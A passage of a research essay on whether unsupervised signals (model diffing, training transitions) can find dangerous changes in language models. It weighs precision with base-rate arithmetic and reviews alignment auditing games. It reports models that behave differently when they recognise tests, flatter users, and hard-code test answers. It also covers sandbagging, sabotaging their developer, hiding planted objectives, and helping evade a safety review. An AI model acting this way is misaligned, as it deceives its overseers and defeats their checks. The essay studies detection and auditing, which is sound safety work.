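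Anthropic then checked whether this recognition affected behaviour. More than 80% of the finished model's responses to 100 of the tempting scenarios mentioned that it might be in a test, and none showed misbehaviour. When the researchers suppressed activation patterns linked to recognising tests, including the four features they had picked out, the responses mentioned testing less often. Suppressing some of these patterns led the model to misbehave in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios, while suppressing ten random features produced no misbehaviour. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios.

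This is a good example of a comparison across training leading to a safety finding. But the researchers had already seen the model mention being tested more often as training went on, so they had some idea what the features might mean. They had also chosen prompts that earlier tests used to provoke misbehaviour. On random chat questions, the ten largest increases mostly reflected conversation layout, such as the colon after "Human". Even on the tempting scenarios, the lists included features for colons in data files and for Japanese characters.

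A second method exaggerated the differences in order to bring out rare behaviour. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. The researchers generated text using

amplified logit = final + α × (final − earlier).

If a word's score rose from 1 to 2 during training, then with α = 1 its amplified score is 3. The amplified model recognised tests more often and earlier. It was also blunter, and sometimes began its reply to a mistaken user by offering "a reality check". Anthropic thought the bluntness was probably a side effect of training the model to flatter less, and warned that taking this training too far could make the model rude.

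For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic again inspected the ten largest increases by hand, under the heading "Unsupervised model diffing". A feature for storytelling prose had become more active on tests involving blackmail and sabotage. The company suggested that the model might have increasingly interpreted the scenarios as stories, but said the significance was unclear. Another feature, which made the model more likely to produce the words "loyal" and "faithful", became much more active early in post-training. It responded to formatting, parts of images and some of the words the model uses to introduce itself. The system card does not settle whether this change was good, bad or irrelevant.

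Alongside the comparison, Anthropic watched a hand-picked set of features related to deception and recognising tests. Its 2026 system cards also report work on model internals. The Claude Opus 4.6 card lists sparse autoencoder features among Anthropic's practical tools for investigating behaviour. The Claude Mythos Preview card includes an analysis of how post-training affected "transgressive actions", which is also a comparison across training but starts from a named kind of misbehaviour.

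### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that unintentionally made GPT-4o overly sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI published an account of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Jiralerspong and Bricken write that model diffing "could have hypothetically flagged" the behaviour before the public encountered it.

They don't test this claim, but it is plausible. Anthropic's comparisons detected a change in the opposite direction, towards bluntness, and the trait was broad enough to affect many ordinary conversations, unlike the assumption about the user's gender. However, Anthropic was using prompts written to test for particular kinds of misbehaviour, including flattery, and its random chat questions turned up mostly features for the layout of conversations. The right feature might have been far down a list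 of thousands.

Someone would also have had to interpret "agrees with the user more warmly" as a fault. Developers want a pleasant assistant, so a modest increase in warmth might have looked like progress. Anthropic faced the reverse problem when it had to decide how much bluntness was too much.

### When people judged harm

Judgements about harm entered these studies at different points:

| Study | Was the text chosen to bring out misbehaviour? | Did harm affect the filtering or rating? | Who decided what mattered? |
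|---|---|---|---|
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | No | Yes, through a list of harms | The researchers, after steering the models |
| Kempf and colleagues | No | Yes, safety counted towards interestingness | The researchers, who knew what the fine-tuned models had learned |
| Tjuatja and Neubig | No | No | Nobody judged harm |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mostly yes | No, features were ranked by increase | Researchers who picked and labelled features |

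The crosscoder study is the clearest test of the third claim, that a standard of danger must exist before detection. The crosscoder separated the features before Claude read any of them and decided which were harmful. The list of harms may well have existed earlier, but the researchers didn't use it to train the crosscoder, and they could have written a different list afterwards and applied it to the same features. So the third claim is false for this kind of difference inside a network. Hodoscope had given similar evidence about the actions of finished agents.

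These comparisons are more impressive for the order in which they found things than for what they found. The researchers had expected the political features, the copyright feature was a safeguard, and Anthropic had already noticed its model talking about tests. The risky financial advice had been planted. None of the studies revealed a serious danger that nobody had thought of, but there may not have been one to find.

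With 9,262 readable features, a filter has to apply the standard first and choose which ones a person will see. It may discard a dangerous feature even after the crosscoder has isolated it. Suppose a crosscoder compared the legal assistant with an earlier version and gave the slanted wording its own feature. The ten passages that activate the feature most strongly might all contain phrases like "appeared unaffected". A language model would probably describe the feature as "comments on a defendant's manner in court" and mark it harmless, because the harm lies in which defendants the comments are about. POLCA's clusters of training examples had the same weakness. A filter could catch this feature if it were instructed to compare how features respond to defendants of different races, but whoever wrote that instruction would already have suspected the problem.

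## What a ranking of changes is worth, and what follow-up adds

Investigators cannot study 9,262 features with equal care, and a long training run might produce as many transitions. Even a signal that cannot identify danger would be valuable if it helped them choose which changes to study first. Its value depends on how rare dangerous changes are, how often the signal flags them, and how often investigators recognise one when they study it.

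### From error rates to precision

Precision follows from three other numbers by Bayes' theorem. Let p be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Flagged targets make up a share p × r of all cases, and flagged harmless cases make up a share (1 − p) × f. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = p r / (p r + (1 − p) f).

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this formula to break-ins on computer networks. Its example is a small network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. A detector that flagged all 20, and only one harmless record in 100,000, would still flag about 10 harmless records a day, so its precision would be 67%. If recall fell to 70%, precision would fall only to 58%. If the detector still caught all 20 but flagged one harmless record in 1,000, precision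 would fall to 2%.

Axelsson concluded that intrusion detection systems are limited mainly by how well they avoid false alarms, not by how well they recognise intrusions. In the published tests that Axelsson reviewed, detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had false positive rates at least ten times too high. Axelsson also took studies of power stations and factories to suggest that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

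### An alarm and a reading order

In a hypothetical training run with 1,000 transitions, five of them dangerous, a signal with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags four of the dangerous transitions and about 50 of the 995 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore about 4 in 54, or 7.4%.

This is poor for an alarm that halts training, because 50 of the 54 stops would be false alarms. For half the stops to be justified at the same recall, developers would need to cut the false positive rate to 0.4%. Yet the signal might look excellent in a published table, because its AUROC is about 0.96 if the scores of dangerous and harmless transitions follow bell curves of equal width.

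The same signal is very useful for deciding what to inspect first. A flagged transition is about 15 times as likely to be dangerous as one chosen at random. When dangerous transitions are rare, this ratio is close to r/f, which is 16 here. Investigators with time for 54 transitions would reach four dangerous ones by following the flags, but only 0.27 on average by choosing at random. Reaching four at random would take 667 inspections on average.

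Reviewers also have to recognise the dangers among the flagged transitions. If they recognise 70% of them, overall recall falls from 80% to 56% (0.8 × 0.7), or 2.8 of the five dangers. If they also wrongly condemn one in ten of the harmless transitions they study, they will report about five false dangers along with the 2.8 real ones. Precision is then 36%, five times that of the flags alone. If each danger has an independent 56% chance of being found, the chance of finding all five is only 5.5%, so a completed review would be weak evidence that nothing dangerous remained.

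### What the order depends on

The 80% recall is an assumption about how danger shows up in networks, and nobody has measured it for transitions during training. A signal computed without information about harm can't guarantee it, because exchanging the harmful and harmless labels leaves every score unchanged. Suppose investigators rank transitions by size, and the five dangerous ones happen to be the smallest:

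| Order of inspection | Dangerous transitions among the first 54 | Average position of the first dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged transitions first | 4 | 11 |
| Random | 0.27 | 167 |
| Largest first, when the dangerous ones are smallest | 0 | 996 |

In that case, investigators would do much better to ignore the ranking. Nghiem's team found that harmful fine-tuning usually moved models further than harmless fine-tuning. That is encouraging, but the harmful training consisted largely of harmful advice. The legal assistant's slanted wording would probably come near the bottom of a list ordered by size.

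Researchers discussed a version of this problem in October 2023, in the comments on *Announcing Timaeus*, a post introducing an organisation that works on developmental interpretability. One commenter expected tools for detecting and locating transitions to be "firing all the time", and so thought that only a way to understand transitions would help with alignment. A researcher involved in the work replied that it was too early to know how many transitions a large language model goes through. The researcher thought that if there are many, they probably vary in size, and the large ones will be easier to find.

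The researcher's example of a large transition was the formation of induction heads, because it changes how the whole network computes. The small example was superposition, in which a network stores several features in overlapping patterns. Features enter superposition through a transition in toy models, so they probably do in larger models too, on a relatively small scale. The researcher didn't expect these small transitions to overwhelm anyone, because they are hard to see.

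That answers the worry about workload, but an analyst who can't see the small transitions will still miss any dangerous ones among them. The researcher acknowledged that the approach might fail if a few large transitions are easy to see but all those that matter for alignment are so small that finding them takes a great deal of computing power or much more sophisticated ideas. The experiments on emergent misalignment have not established where harmful changes fall in the range of sizes.

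### A ranking that finds one kind of problem

Company auditors already work from rankings like these, because a year's accounts may contain hundreds of thousands of entries and they can examine only a few. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, planted five kinds of anomaly in the ledgers of four real companies, then ranked the entries with detectors that used no labels. In the largest ledger, which had about 280,000 entries, 100 entries chosen at random would contain 1.5 anomalies on average. Three of the detectors averaged 98 anomalies in their top 100.

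That is 65 times better than chance, but it is misleading because at least 95.8 of the 98 were of a single kind, payments or charges booked to a previously unused account. The detectors flagged entries that didn't fit the structure they had learned, and these entries stood out because the researchers had encoded the data so that each unused account had its own column. Another detector found only a third as many anomalies, but they were of several kinds.

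Gronewald and colleagues used anomaly detectors to rank the entries in a public ledger of 102,429 artificial entries with eight kinds of anomaly. The detector with the most hits in its first 1,000 entries didn't reach an example of one kind until position 4,641. Two less precise detectors found at least one example of all eight kinds within 1,386 entries. The researchers therefore propose a score that credits each kind of anomaly only up to its fair share of the reviewer's time.

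They also retrained a detector on the reviewers' verdicts. On the public ledger, this raised hits per 100 reviews from 40.0 to 68.3, but the average number of kinds found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. Developers who tune a signal on the dangerous transitions they have already found might likewise get more hits but few new kinds. For unforeseen dangers, the number of different kinds near the top of the ranking matters more than the number of hits.

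### Finding a behaviour that someone has hidden

The 70% recognition rate in the invented case was also a guess, but researchers have tested follow-up directly. In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team tries to discover it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective involving reward hacking (scoring well in training by exploiting flaws in how answers are graded) and trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

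AI agents have done worse at the same game. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that could chat with the model, search the model's training data and inspect its internals won 13% of the time. The agent tended to stick to its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on a new one.

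Interpretability tools and the search of training data were key to winning. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool and guessed that the model recommended bottled water too often. It then asked for travel advice about Switzerland, and the model advised packing bottled water. Anthropic also tested an agent that held hundreds of conversations at once. It brought out seven of ten planted behaviours but left a person with many suspicious transcripts to read, who again had to decide which to read first.

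*AuditBench* is a larger test, with 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to admit it. The investigator, another AI model called Claude Haiku 4.5, was told that its target had a planted behaviour but not which one. It made ten guesses after writing 25,000 tokens (fragments of words), and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

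With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having the target continue varied plain-text openings, supplied by another model, instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that read or altered the target's internals helped less. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder training against confessing, but made results slightly worse on models with stronger training against confessing. In the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

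Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators can miss a problem even when a tool gives them useful evidence. One of their models cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the tests' expected answers. A sparse autoencoder showed active features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the investigators still asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Similarly, a transition could be flagged correctly and the follow-up could still fail because the investigators don't think of the right explanation.

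### When most suspects are innocent

The investigators in these games knew that there was something to find. An investigator with 54 flagged transitions, 50 of them harmless, would not know whether a given transition had anything to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models with distracting quirks, and the investigators could not reliably tell these from models that concealed their abilities.

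People did much better in a game with less deceptive targets. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations and scored them for various kinds of bad behaviour. A human auditor then had two hours to classify the five models, and classified them all correctly.

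The agent's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two also sabotaged clearly in their conversations, and the scores of individual conversations usually reflected it. But all five models misbehaved in scattered ways, and averaging over thousands of conversations hid the evidence. The auditor found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

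One of the most useful scores measured unprompted bizarre behaviour, a broad category that does not mention sabotage. This is good evidence that ranking by strangeness can help a person find harm. It is less direct evidence about unsupervised signals, because the scores came from a language model that already contained a great deal of information about what is bizarre in an assistant. The auditor also knew to look for sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues expect models that make only subtle, deniable mistakes to be much harder to catch.

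### Follow-up on behaviour nobody planted

People investigating a real danger would have no known answer to check their findings against. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, an automated procedure for investigating behaviour that nobody planted. CHIVE runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts and collects 30 answers to each. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out something unexpected. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Another model judges whether these experiments support the agent's explanation.

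In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", although it didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 answers. In another case, a model had helped an employee covertly get around a safety review, and the agent traced this to an instruction to be direct, honest and bold.

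Nobody gave CHIVE a list of behaviours to find, but a language model had to judge what was unexpected, and a person would still have to decide which of the thousands of results mattered. Each investigation costs $1 to $2 in model fees, so developers could investigate all 1,000 transitions in the invented run for at most $2,000, and the order would hardly matter. A ranking saves a lot only when follow-up is expensive, as it is when people have to do it. CHIVE starts from a visible oddity in a model's answers, whereas an investigator who starts from an internal change must first find out whether it affects behaviour.

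Karvonen and colleagues used their results to test three tools that read a model's activations. One is a sparse autoencoder, and the other two describe activations in ordinary language. An AI agent had to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change the behaviour, either from the conversation alone or with one of the tools. None of the tools improved its predictions on either of the two models tested.

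The researchers suggest that the same kinds of tools had done well in auditing games because a planted behaviour often shows up as an active concept absent from the prompt, such as a secret word, so an investigator can look for whatever is out of place. Natural behaviours usually depend on something already in the prompt. The tools tended to show both that feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never that the feature caused the behaviour.

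Karvonen's test let the agent read the model's internals but not alter them, and altering them might have been more informative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists as an open problem how to make internal tools clearly useful to investigating agents. So far, the tools have helped most when researchers planted the behaviour in a way that left conspicuous traces, so the tools' success in those cases is a poor guide to how much they would add on natural transitions.

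### What a signal can provide besides an order

Many unsupervised signals show where a change is as well as ranking it. A jump in λ places the change between two checkpoints, and WeightWatch identifies particular directions in particular layers. Developers can then compare the model just before and just after the change, instead of searching the finished model for something unspecified.

POLCA and WeightWatch also supply inputs that the change affects. These inputs are probably more useful to an investigator than the rank itself, since the agents in *AuditBench* often failed because they lacked a good hypothesis to test.

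For the legal assistant, a signal might pick out a few hundred sentencing opinions whose losses changed at one transition. An agent could get a recommended sentence for each case from the checkpoints before and after the transition. It could then change one detail at a time, such as the charge or the defendant's age or name, as CHIVE does with prompts. If changing the name altered the recommended sentence only after the transition, the investigators would have found the slant, even if nobody had suspected it when training began.

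The agent would still have to think of changing the name. That is an obvious test in a courtroom setting, but other dangers may depend on details that nobody thinks to vary. Someone must also recognise that a criminal sentence shouldn't depend on a name. Follow-up therefore still needs a description of danger, but it can be much more general than one written beforehand would need to be.

Finding a change and its inputs helps to discover a danger, but it doesn't establish that the change is dangerous. For example, Jiralerspong and Bricken's method located features for hiking trails as precisely as features for political propaganda.

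### Pausing because nobody understands a change

A more ambitious argument doesn't require follow-up. If developers decide that no unexplained change is acceptable in a sufficiently powerful model, then detecting such a change is enough to justify a pause. They don't need to know what the danger looks like, because the rule depends on whether they understand the change.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a rule of this kind for AI development. An independent auditor would select a piece of work, such as a new data set or a change to the training recipe, and question the people responsible for it. They would have to answer without help from AI. If they could not show that they understood the work, they would have to pause its development and hold back any release that depended on it until they could. Repeated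 failures would have heavier consequences, including withdrawing releases.

Bodkin and colleagues make an exception for the inside of the model. They don't expect staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, or to understand deep learning better than the rest of the industry does. The exception is sensible, because without it the rule would stop almost all work on large models. But it also means that their proposal would not pause a training run over an unexplained transition, and there seems to be no published proposal that would.

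The sceptic replies that developers would be pausing because they don't understand a change, which doesn't show that the change is dangerous. The signal's precision stays at 7.4% however developers respond to a flag. They also have to decide which models the rule covers. A company would probably not stop training a program that sorts photographs because of an unexplained jump in λ. Applying the rule only to powerful models already involves a judgement about danger, though a very general one.

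The reply is right about what the signal shows, but the policy could still be worth having. In the invented run, a pause at a flagged transition leads investigators to a real danger with probability 0.074 × 0.7, or 5.2%. If finding the danger lets the developers prevent the harm, the pause is worthwhile when the harm would be at least 19 times as bad as the pause. Pausing at the 946 unflagged transitions as well would find 0.7 more dangers on average. Those extra pauses would be worthwhile only if the harm were at least 1,350 times as bad as one pause, though a catastrophe may easily exceed that.

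The calculation leaves out changes that nobody can explain, such as the fifth stage that Hoogland and Wang's team found. A developer with a strict rule would have had to stop training there permanently. In practice, a company losing weeks of training would be under strong pressure to accept a superficial explanation, and its staff might eventually stop believing the alarms, as Axelsson's operators did.

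A less disruptive rule would let training continue while investigators study the saved checkpoints, and hold back only the release. The company would lose little if the change turned out to be harmless, but might waste some later training if it were dangerous. This rule would not be enough for a model that could do harm during training, for example by acting on real computer systems.

### Measuring the gain over random selection

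An experiment could measure how much a ranking helps investigators find harmful changes. Researchers would train a set of models in which many changes occur at known times. About half the changes would be harmful, in several different ways, and the rest would be harmless but useful. One group of investigators would get the changes ranked by an unsupervised signal, and another would get them in random order. Both groups would have the same number of hours, and neither would know which list it had or how many of the changes were harmful.

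The researchers would count the harmful changes each group confirmed, the different kinds among them, and the harmless changes the group wrongly judged harmful. A third group could work from a list ordered by tests for known dangers, which would show how much describing the danger in advance helps.

The experiment would need many harmful changes. With the invented numbers, 54 investigations would confirm 2.8 dangers in the ranked group and 0.19 in the random group. That difference would be obvious after a few training runs. But if the ranking only doubled the number of dangers found, the researchers would need roughly 120 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They could reduce the number of runs by planting more dangers than a real run is likely to contain and correcting for the base rate afterwards.

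Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on training checkpoints. Gronewald and colleagues compared rankings with chance for a fixed amount of reviewing, but they ranked bookkeeping entries and used labels in place of most of the reviewers' judgement. Hodoscope's designers also measured reviewing effort, but their reviewers examined the behaviour of finished agents. In *AuditBench*, investigators using different tools were allowed the same amount of effort, but every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot show how much time a good ranking would save them on harmless changes.
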